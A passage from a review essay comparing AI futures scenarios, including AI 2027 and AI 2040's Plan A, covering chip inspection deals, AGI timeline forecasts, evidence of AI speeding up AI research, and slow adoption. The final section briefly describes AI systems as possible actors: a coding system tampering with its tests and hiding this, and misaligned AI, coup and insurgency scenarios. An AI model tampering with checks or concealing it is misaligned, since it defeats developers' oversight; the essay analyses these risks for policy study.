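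Lui supports further work on checks that chips are doing only inference, but worries about relying on them too heavily. The plan does avoid one of the hardest problems, which is regulating AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects detailed rules for these devices to face severe political obstacles. They are also much harder to monitor than a data center the size of a small city.

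### Political will and espionage

Friedman mainly objects that inspections can show whether a country is keeping an agreement but can't give it a reason to want one. Washington would least like to concede the access and time that make the deal attractive to Beijing. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to China like containment. He also thinks the scenario gives each country the other's strengths. The American president suddenly directs private companies with ease, and the Chinese Communist Party opens its research to outsiders.

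"AI 2040: Plan A" does not claim that the politics are easy. Friedman reports that individual authors gave the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, while Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it. The authors also put the chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at 48 percent. If the risk is the same each year, that is about 6 percent a year, and a deal made in 2029 would have roughly even odds of reaching 2040 without serious damage. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A, but he recommends it because he considers the alternatives worse.

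Friedman notes that each country would also have to trust the other not to use its inspectors as spies. Publishing AI research would leave fewer commercial secrets to steal, but inspectors might still learn about military work or find weaknesses in a data center's defenses. Kokotajlo compares the deal to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly while Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project. Rivals can cooperate despite espionage, but those two countries were fighting the same enemy, and the damage from AI in 2029 might still be mostly hypothetical.

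### What the plan might damage

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the monitoring of chips could turn into surveillance of people, because governments would have physical access to nearly all AI use when people rely on AI for business, politics and private advice. The plan guarantees that some services won't keep records of conversations, but these would account for only a tiny share of computing power. The plan also bans more advanced open-weight models, which people could otherwise run on their own machines.

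Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would probably be worse under Plans B, C and D, where fewer companies and countries would have the best AI and the public would know less about it. He also conceded that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights and with much more private use. The critic's harder question was what would stop two governments from keeping the inspections and dropping the privacy rules, and Kokotajlo answered that every plan has this problem.

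Davidson fears that if the deal collapsed after China had caught up, China's industrial strength might let it win the new race, which he thinks would probably lead to a global dictatorship. Even so, he believes the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

Some critics would prefer to stop altogether. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls AI 2040 the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen but doubts it would work as written. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to arrive at wrong answers. He hopes that trying Plan A would produce enough evidence to persuade leaders to switch to Plan S. Another critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, argues that publishing research could help someone find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, in which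 case inspecting giant data centers wouldn't help.

Kokotajlo replied that Plan S might even be better. AI 2040 favors Plan A mainly because it expects a complete halt to break down before anyone has learned how to proceed safely. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, also quoted by Mowshowitz, rejects the premise of both plans because he doesn't think superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. If he is right, the inspections would be expensive and would protect against a much smaller danger than the plan assumes.

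### Evidence from 2026

In April, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were aiming to use AI throughout the economy, not to achieve AGI. A government with that goal has less reason to accept foreign inspectors in order to avoid losing a race to superintelligence. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* similarly argues that a confident country about eight months behind in AI and ahead in many other industries may not feel it needs rescuing. Kokotajlo conceded that his argument for why China would want a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or didn't see that a gap of a few months could be fatal. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want one.

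The May summit in Beijing, which led to plans for further talks on AI, makes a hotline or an exchange of safety information more likely. Either would be a much smaller concession than letting the other side switch off one's chips.

The best evidence that Chinese views may be moving toward those in *AI 2040: Plan A* is an essay published in November in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a LessWrong post, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

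The essay is evidence against the claim that Beijing would dismiss the danger, but weaker evidence about whether Beijing would accept this remedy. As Friedman argues, Chinese leaders could understand the risk and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under international inspection.

American AI companies have shown mixed support for the ideas in Plan A. Anthropic praised export controls on chips in a 2026 post on how to keep America ahead of China, whereas Plan A would have Washington help China catch up. But after AI 2040 appeared, 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking for the government to be able to slow AI development and coordinate the slowdown with other countries. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the petition, which he found very encouraging.

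Friedman would start with smaller agreements, such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections of civilian data centers, and concessions that either side could reverse. Plan A's authors have also been working on smaller steps. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power they use for research, safety and customers, with outside auditors checking the figures. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen give an example of a company cutting research on making AI more capable from 66 to 20 percent of its computing power. They admit their basic auditing method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

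These audits could begin in the United States without China's consent. They would also let inspectors practice on cooperating companies before anyone had to rely on the same methods against a rival state.

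## When AGI arrives

*AI 2040* sets its deal in 2029 because, in its scenario, a race would otherwise produce superintelligence in 2030. Most security scenarios have no such deadline. RAND's eight futures are undated, and CNAS takes AGI as given.

Some researchers who write for governments give a rough range. Negele and colleagues think AGI, by their definition, could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, convened about 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa to consider how capable AI might be by 2030. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe five trajectories, from a stall in which AI barely improves to exponential progress that ends in superintelligence. They consider a stall unlikely and want governments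 to prepare for AGI or superintelligence to arrive within five years, though they say it could take as little as one or two.

The AI Futures Project publishes probability distributions that give the chance AI will have reached a given milestone by each date. It revises them every few months, so readers can see how often its forecasters change their estimates.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

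The simplest number to follow is the median, the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AGI will exist. For these forecasts, the project defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
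| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | Little changed |

The first two rows come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had the earliest median forecast of the *AI 2027* team. Alexander, whose median was later, suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers treat the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast, meaning that about four-fifths of the futures the team considered possible would be slower.

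Both forecasters pushed their dates back during 2025, Lifland partly because the group had corrected its model, and Kokotajlo because he thought events were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. Several newspapers then reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his predicted date for the end of the world, but they were comparing his old most likely year, 2027, with his new median. His median moved later by about two and a half years.

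Within months, the forecast dates began moving earlier again. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) attributes the change of mood to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that programmers found could finish sizable projects on its own. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians moved by a similar amount.

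Kokotajlo's year-and-a-half revision came partly from new METR data on how long a task AI can handle. He now thought this length was doubling every four months, not every five and a half. A newer model had also impressed him, so he lowered his estimate of what an automated coder would need to handle from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one. Cutting the requirement to a third saves log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings. At four months each, that is about six months, so perhaps a third of the revision came from his new opinion about how much ability is enough.

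These revisions are small compared with earlier ones. Judging by the odds he gave for 2040, Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. By November 2020 it was 2030. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. But a shift of two or three years matters much more when the expected date is three years away. An agency that had planned around Kokotajlo's median since April 2025 would have had to extend its schedule and then shorten it again within 16 months.

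The August 2026 forecasts are also narrower, because they are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, without any slowdown ordered by a government. The AI Futures Project admits that its earlier forecasts were unclear about this. Its supporting documents implied that the forecasters had allowed for such slowdowns, but some forecasters had assumed there would be none. The rows of the table are therefore not strictly comparable.

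An official estimating when AGI will actually arrive has to account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development, and a 30 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to miss that date. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent. The adjustment could be large, particularly if governments follow the advice in *AI 2040*.

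### From a coding speedup to a date

By mid-2026 METR's measurements had become harder to use. Wiblin points out that the best models had reached the top of METR's scale, because METR couldn't design standard tasks long enough to make them fail. It was also unclear how long a task AI would have to complete before a company could do without programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

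Their simplest model extrapolates uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for (uplift − 1), and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. So (uplift − 1) must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, and the automated coder arrives in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, they take about 15 months, and it arrives in November 2027.

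Other plausible inputs give quite different dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |

The target matters least, since raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the project's full model, adds less than four months. The present uplift matters much more, but nobody has measured it well. Anthropic's employees estimated it at 4 on average in an April 2026 survey, which is probably too high. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

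The 3.5-month doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that means (uplift − 1) doubled about every two months. Lifland and his co-authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey covered an unusually capable model. Some of the apparent growth may also come from comparing different statistics, since the first number is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

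A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised the more basic objection that a large uplift doesn't prove a company could do without its programmers. An AI could make every programmer 20 times faster and still produce nothing once they had left. The model assumes that AI's ability to replace programmers grows with the uplift it gives them. This is reasonable if AI gradually takes over more of the work, but less so if a few essential jobs, such as deciding what to build, remain difficult for it.

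The project also extrapolated from METR's task lengths and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo found the agreement striking and became somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs for all three, so the methods could easily share the same mistake. The group concedes that it may have subconsciously picked numbers that confirmed its existing views.

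### Grading AI 2027

Because *AI 2027* has dates, people can check its predictions against events. The main graders so far have been Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario. Their *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July they raised the preliminary figure to about 75 percent. The August update put it at roughly 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures one includes and how one combines them.

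In *AI 2027*, the passage from full coding automation to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75 percent of the story's pace, reaching that point would take 28 months, until August 2027. At 60 percent, it would take 35 months, until March 2028. A person could therefore accept that *AI 2027* has been running well behind schedule and still expect automated coding within about a year of the story's date.

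In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions using a less flattering method, despite their interest in the result. They combined the predictions by category, which gave 58 to 66 percent, whereas averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 percent. Not all of the later rise to 70–90 percent comes from faster progress, because by August they had dropped some older predictions and changed how they scored AI's effect on research.

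AI 2027's technical predictions have held up better than its political ones. Its authors think the early-2026 section, on coding automation, was very accurate. The scenario put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and one measure in August showed a gap of about seven months. It also had China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, but its authors found no sign of this. They also did not think Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the level of security the scenario gave OpenBrain. Their largest error, according to the survey they had chosen, was overestimating public attention to AI. These are only a few predictions, but a security analyst might reasonably trust the scenario more on software than on the Chinese government's actions.

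### The November revision

On November 10, 2026, the project moved its dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update responded to a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that the use of AI was making progress about 1.7 times faster, which would put this speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

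Kokotajlo and his co-authors all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, previously gave this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. *AI 2027* places it in August 2027.

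METR's estimate covers one company and is very uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, if AI again accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. The project published its post in a hurry and warns that its modeling may contain errors, though it doubts they would overturn the main conclusion.

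The grading is another reason for caution. In August, the group thought AI's effect on the speed of research was well behind the story's schedule. Three months later, it put the effect five months ahead. Some of this shift may be real acceleration, but an estimate that can change so much in three months was not very reliable.

Forecasts of early arrival have also reached defense readers. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) wrote in Defense One, a military-affairs publication, that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. An official could now read both that article and a RAND scenario that gives no date for AGI.

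### Why other forecasts are later

Sarma and colleagues report much later dates in their RAND review of AGI forecasting. In the latest large survey of AI researchers they found, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Even with the same definition, changing a question's wording can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power gave dates in the 2030s. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median for AGI was February 2033 in early September 2026, according to a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

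The 2047 figure comes from a survey published in 2025 but conducted in 2023, before coding agents were very useful. The median had fallen by 13 years since a survey one year earlier. An official who cites 2047 in late 2026 is therefore citing what researchers thought three years earlier.

Not all newer forecasts agree with the AI Futures Project, however. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), compares several, including one from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). In spring 2026, the panel's median forecast for AGI's arrival was 2050. LEAP counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms the top 10 percent of experts on 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

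Different definitions can't explain most of this gap. Apart from the limit on cost, LEAP's standard looks no harder to meet than the AI Futures Project's, which requires AI to match top experts at virtually everything. Yet the panel's median is more than 20 years later than Kokotajlo's. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data and definition.

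Recent experience favors the earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to discount the LEAP median, but it doesn't show that the panel is wrong by two decades, since forecasters can underestimate the next test score and still be right that AI will take a long time to match the last few human skills.

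Wiblin gives three reasons why METR's results might overstate what AI can do in real jobs. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software jobs, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train a model on the result. AI does worse at messy work, such as managing a shop with real staff and suppliers. METR's main measure also requires only a 50 percent success rate, and at that level there are many tasks an AI fails on every attempt. METR also compares AI with people who are new to a project, whereas an experienced employee might finish in a tenth of the time.

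Lee's main complaint is about a different forecast, in *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich. Its list of predictions for the next 12 months ends with "AGI 2027" but does not define AGI. Benaich grades his own predictions each year, and counted two of the previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Without a definition, it is hard to see how he will grade this one, and the date is of little use to planners.

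### Planning without a date

There is a good case for leaving the date open. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 and back to 2028 in under a year and a half, and governments would not want to redesign an alliance after each revision. A scenario about a Chinese lead in AGI can be useful whenever AGI arrives. Dates also draw attention away from the rest of the work, which might deserve it more. Newspapers, for example, reported a revised median as a failed prophecy.

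A plan that needs ten years may be proposed when only two are available. The part of Kokotajlo's August forecast that relies on coding uplift gives a 10 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher by April 2027, 50 percent by November 2028 and 90 percent by September 2036. On those figures, a two-year program started that August would have slightly better than even odds of finishing before such a researcher exists, and a ten-year program would have about one chance in ten. If the LEAP panel is right, there is plenty of time for both programs.

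If a scenario has no date, readers can't tell whether a policy would take effect before AGI arrives. Pavel and colleagues, for example, favor keeping America's lead in research talent. An American who starts college in 2027 will probably finish a doctorate around 2036. Paying for that education may be an excellent policy, but it is a poor way to prepare for AGI in 2028. Giving visas to researchers who already have doctorates would serve the same aim much sooner.

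Sarma and colleagues propose triggers to address this problem: observable events that should make officials reconsider their plans. One is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. But a trigger helps only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose AI can reliably complete two-week projects, or 80 hours of work, and the length of project it can handle doubles every four months. Reaching Kokotajlo's one-year requirement for an automated coder, about 2,000 hours, would take log₂(25), or 4.6, doublings, which is around 19 months. That is long enough to improve security at data centers but too short to build a new chip factory. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI is one to four years away, governments would have to compress much of the preparation the paper describes, or events might overtake it.

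Undated scenarios could avoid much of the difficulty if they included an estimate of how long each recommendation would take. Negele and colleagues come close to doing this. They want the European Commission's president to order a report on preparing for AGI, produced within six months by a small expert team with a politically prominent leader.

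## What drives change, automated AI research or adoption by institutions

The AI Futures Project expects AGI soon largely because it thinks AI will speed up AI research, and this speedup also drives its scenarios as AGI approaches. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's systems go from superhuman coding to superintelligence in nine months, while most of the world has barely begun to use them.

In most security scenarios, power shifts when governments and firms put AI to use. In one of RAND's eight futures, the United States and its allies gain because they adopt AGI faster than their rivals. CNAS likewise argues that a country gains little from AGI until its organizations can do something valuable with it. A government can track adoption through data such as sales, hiring and productivity figures, but faster research might be visible only inside a few companies.

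### How AI would speed up AI research

In the AI Futures Project's model, researchers choose experiments, programmers write the code and chips run it. The results improve training methods, which produce more capable AI. That AI then takes over more of the programming and, later, more of the work of choosing experiments.

Programming is the first part of AI research to be automated. AI takes over a few coding tasks, then most of them fairly quickly, and then automation slows down as it reaches the hardest ones. Automating programming alone can't speed up research very much. If programming took half of a team's time and AI did it instantly, the team would work at most twice as fast, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

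A larger speed-up requires better "research taste", the ability to judge what is worth trying. Lifland's version of the model assumes that a company's best researchers get about four times as much out of their experiments as the median researcher. An AI with better judgment than any of them could make more progress with the same chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes an early sign of this. On an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own ideas and achieved a 97 percent improvement in about the time two human researchers took to achieve 23 percent. The comparison is limited to two people and one problem, though, and that problem had a score to improve, which many research questions don't.

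Good ideas also get harder to find. Suppose each doubling in the efficiency of AI software makes the next doubling take 1.5 times as much research. If the improved AI does research 1.8 times as fast, the next doubling takes 83 percent as long (1.5/1.8), and progress keeps accelerating. If it does research only 1.2 times as fast, the next doubling takes 25 percent longer, and the acceleration dies out. The increase in research needed and the gain in research speed are both very uncertain, and fairly small changes in them determine whether the result is an intelligence explosion or a slowdown.

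Computing power is another limit, because all the AI researchers at a company would have to share its chips. Training time also slows progress, because a better training method doesn't produce a better AI until someone trains a model with it. The AI Futures Project left training time out of its forecasting model until August 2026, and adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely.

The forecasters' April 2026 dates give some idea of how long a takeoff might last. Kokotajlo's median dates for the automated coder and for AGI were about a year apart, and Lifland's were about three years apart, with superintelligence later still. This gap varies much more across individual simulations. In August their co-author Halstead adjusted the model's results, capping the gap at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of the simulations because AI might also speed up chip production. Halstead also set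 a minimum gap of six months in a quarter of the simulations, in case the model had missed some delays.

### A year of progress in a week

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 speeds up progress in algorithms about 50-fold, so a year of normal progress takes about a week and a decade takes about ten weeks. If a legislature spent three months on a bill, it would be regulating systems more than a decade of normal progress behind the newest ones.

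The labor behind this has increased far more than 50-fold. OpenBrain's 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking at 50 times human speed, do as much thinking as 15 million people. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that most of this thinking goes to waste because the company has too few chips to test all the ideas.

Training time could reduce the speed-up much further. If a new model took two months to train, researchers working 50 times faster would make about eight years of progress before training ended, and the model would include none of it. OpenBrain largely avoids this problem by updating its models' weights every day. Daily updates may work for many improvements, but a fundamentally different design would probably require training a new model from scratch.

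IFP says progress could also be limited if companies run short of useful training data, or if the skills AI learns on problems with checkable answers don't carry over to messier work. In the latter case, a 50-fold speed-up could produce an AI that is extraordinary at mathematics but mediocre at negotiation. The speed-up applies to algorithms, not to the construction of chip factories, which takes years. People could also stop the process deliberately, as they do in *AI 2040*.

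Even fully automated research might only maintain the current rate of progress, according to IFP. AI companies have sustained that rate partly by using many more chips and hiring more researchers every year. If this growth slows and ideas keep getting harder to find, companies may need a great deal of AI labor to progress at the same pace.

### Why adoption could take decades

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about AGI to three questions. One, about capability, is whether larger versions of present systems will be enough or AGI needs a new approach. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, has argued that language models don't understand the world and can't plan. If he is right, and if such models can't invent whatever is missing, the research loop would stall until people invented it. The other two questions are how fast takeoff and diffusion will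 be.

When AGI will arrive and when it will transform the economy are separate questions. Sarma and colleagues call people "economic skeptics" if they don't expect AGI to transform the economy until the 2040s or later, though they may expect AGI itself soon.

Electrification is the usual example of slow diffusion. Many factory owners first used an electric motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned, which changed little. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines to suit the work. That often required a new building, along with managers and workers who knew how to use it.

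Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, making useful products with it, and getting people and organizations to change how they work. They think the last will hold AI back, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a sepsis warning tool that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

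Adoption also takes time because people have to learn where AI helps. In a 2023 experiment that Sarma and colleagues describe, consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's abilities, but did substantially worse on tasks outside them. Later models can do far more, but firms still have to find out which tasks these models do well.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Sarma and colleagues also cite, argues that past technological revolutions favored the countries that were best at spreading a new technology through their economies, not necessarily those that invented it. That history supports CNAS's argument about turning AI into national power.

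Unlike electric motors, a sufficiently capable AI might be able to redesign a factory. That would shorten delays inside organizations, but not those caused by licensing rules, labor disputes or construction. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for regulated and physical work, and weaker for software companies, including AI companies, that can replace their own tools whenever they like.

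### Evidence from inside AI companies

In its November revision, the AI Futures Project relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. On the report's main public measure, an index that combines models' scores on many tests, Anthropic's models have been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

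The estimate depends heavily on how METR analyzes the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but its reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the recent acceleration are among the missing parts. Readers have to take METR's word for this, although it helps that METR doesn't seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. (RSI is recursive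 self-improvement, or AI building better AI.)

However, IFP says that as of August 2026, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up. The two results may be compatible. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration becomes clear only when one includes models that Anthropic has not released. If so, people relying on public models would have missed it.

Doubling the rate of AI progress would take much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through better software and more computing power for training. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one unit, software must contribute three to double the total from two to four. But software research needs chips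 for experiments as well as researchers. If software progress is proportional to the square root of each, tripling it with the same chips takes nine times as much research labor.

Cotra's range for this calculation is four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find raises the estimate to roughly ten, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. Such reports may be unreliable. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20 percent faster when they were 19 percent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

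A tenfold increase is also hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's August estimate that AI was making programmers about twice as fast. Either that estimate was much too low, or things changed very quickly, or AI has not really doubled Anthropic's overall progress. The redacted evidence might settle this.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. In an amended securities filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

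OpenAI's figures show that the automation of AI research is uneven. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference.

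If tasks like these made up all of a researcher's work and the agents did their 46 percent instantly, the researcher would still have to do the other 54 percent and would work at most 1.9 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require the agents to do 90 percent of the work. The real share is probably lower than 46 percent, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and many tasks take longer than four hours.

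Agents can also do work that nobody would have had time for. OpenAI says its agents do three days of work for each day a human researcher works, according to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). But the extra experiments are probably less valuable than those researchers would have run anyway. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures because research has many other bottlenecks. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

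### Evidence from the rest of the economy

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centers has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the investment goes to imports. The stock-market boom that came with it brings the total to about 0.6 percent.

These figures cover spending on AI and the effect of higher share prices, not what AI does for the people who use it. A data center adds the same amount to GDP while it is under construction, however useful its AI turns out to be. Furman sees early signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large".

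*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), gives more direct evidence about adoption. It finds that consumers and firms are taking up AI rapidly, but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. The effects on employment and productivity appear small so far, and the recent improvement in productivity probably has older causes. The researchers did most of their analysis in June 2026, so the paper can't show much about the agents released since then.

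We can't judge from small effects in 2026 how large the later ones will be, as the history of electricity shows. Furman and the Federal Reserve economists found roughly what we would expect to see now whether AI turns out to be unimportant or transformative in 2045. Their evidence does count against the idea that AI is already changing the whole economy as fast as it is changing the AI companies.

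### Fast research and slow adoption together

METR and the Federal Reserve economists could both be right, since METR studied one company that builds AI, whereas the economists studied millions of firms that might use it. Research and adoption can each be fast or slow, so there are four combinations:

| | Organizations adopt AI quickly | Organizations adopt AI slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **AI research accelerates** | Wealth and power shift within a few years, as in *AI 2027* after 2027 | A few companies get far ahead while the economy changes little |
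| **AI research keeps its present pace** | Countries that use AI well gain most, even with slightly worse models | Change takes decades, as it did with electricity |

Suppose research is fast and adoption is slow. In 2029 an American company's AI makes ten years of progress in one year. The company sells a weaker version, but hospitals are still negotiating contracts for the previous model and factories are waiting for robots. Official statistics show productivity growing at 2.5 percent a year, up from 2 percent. Treasury officials conclude from this that they have plenty of time.

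The company's best AI can find serious flaws in software that governments and banks use worldwide. Exploiting them takes one organization and some computers, so an intelligence agency with access to the AI could benefit within weeks. Shipyards and missile factories might need ten years to benefit as much. The balance of power would therefore shift in cyber operations long before it did in shipbuilding. An analyst who waited for AI to appear in economic figures would notice the cyber shift much too late. It would also be a mistake to equate the best model with national power, because new fleets would come much later than the model.

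In *AI 2027*, fast research leads to fast adoption through special economic zones, which take only about a year to start producing robots on a huge scale. This conflicts with the history of electrification more than the coding forecasts do, because it requires governments to provide land, permits and workers very quickly. In the scenario, competition with China gives them a strong motive, and superhuman advisers make the job easier. Someone could accept everything in *AI 2027* about automated research and still think this stage would take ten years.

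A government worried about fast research would therefore need different warning signs from one worried about adoption. One trigger that Sarma and colleagues propose for fast research is AI automating more than half of AI research. Since automation might only maintain the existing pace of progress, officials would also need to track how fast the models improve. OpenAI's 46 percent covers only short tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so it does not measure how close the company is to that trigger.

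## Misalignment, adversary states and the agency of AI systems

If countries gain power mainly by putting AI to use, the obvious danger is a rival that uses it better or uses it to attack. If AI systems do the research that makes them more capable, they could themselves become a danger. National-security scenarios mostly focus on the rival and AI-safety scenarios on the AI, though both kinds cover each danger to some extent.

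### Tools, hazards and actors

An AI system can be a tool that does what its owner wants, such as helping a general plan a blockade. It can be a hazard that does harm nobody intended, like a faulty reactor. Or it can be an actor, with aims it pursues even when people try to stop it. These categories can overlap. A coding system that tampers with its tests is a hazard, but if it also hides the tampering from its developers, it starts to look like an actor. The difference matters because an actor may work around people's precautions.

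| Work | Main danger | Role of AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | A misaligned AI that people keep using because China is close behind | Tools at first, actors by September 2027 |
| *AI 2040* | Loss of control, or a few people in command of superintelligence | Possible actors, confined and monitored |
| RAND's eight futures | A loss of American power | Mostly tools, sometimes hazards, actors in The AGI Coup |
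| RAND's Robot Insurgency | An attack that nobody can trace in time | Actors with unknown motives |
| *Superpowers and AGI* | China gaining more from AGI than the United States does | Mostly tools, with loss of control as one mechanism of five |
| *Off Target* | Armed forces that depend on AI they can't trust | Hazards that could become actors |

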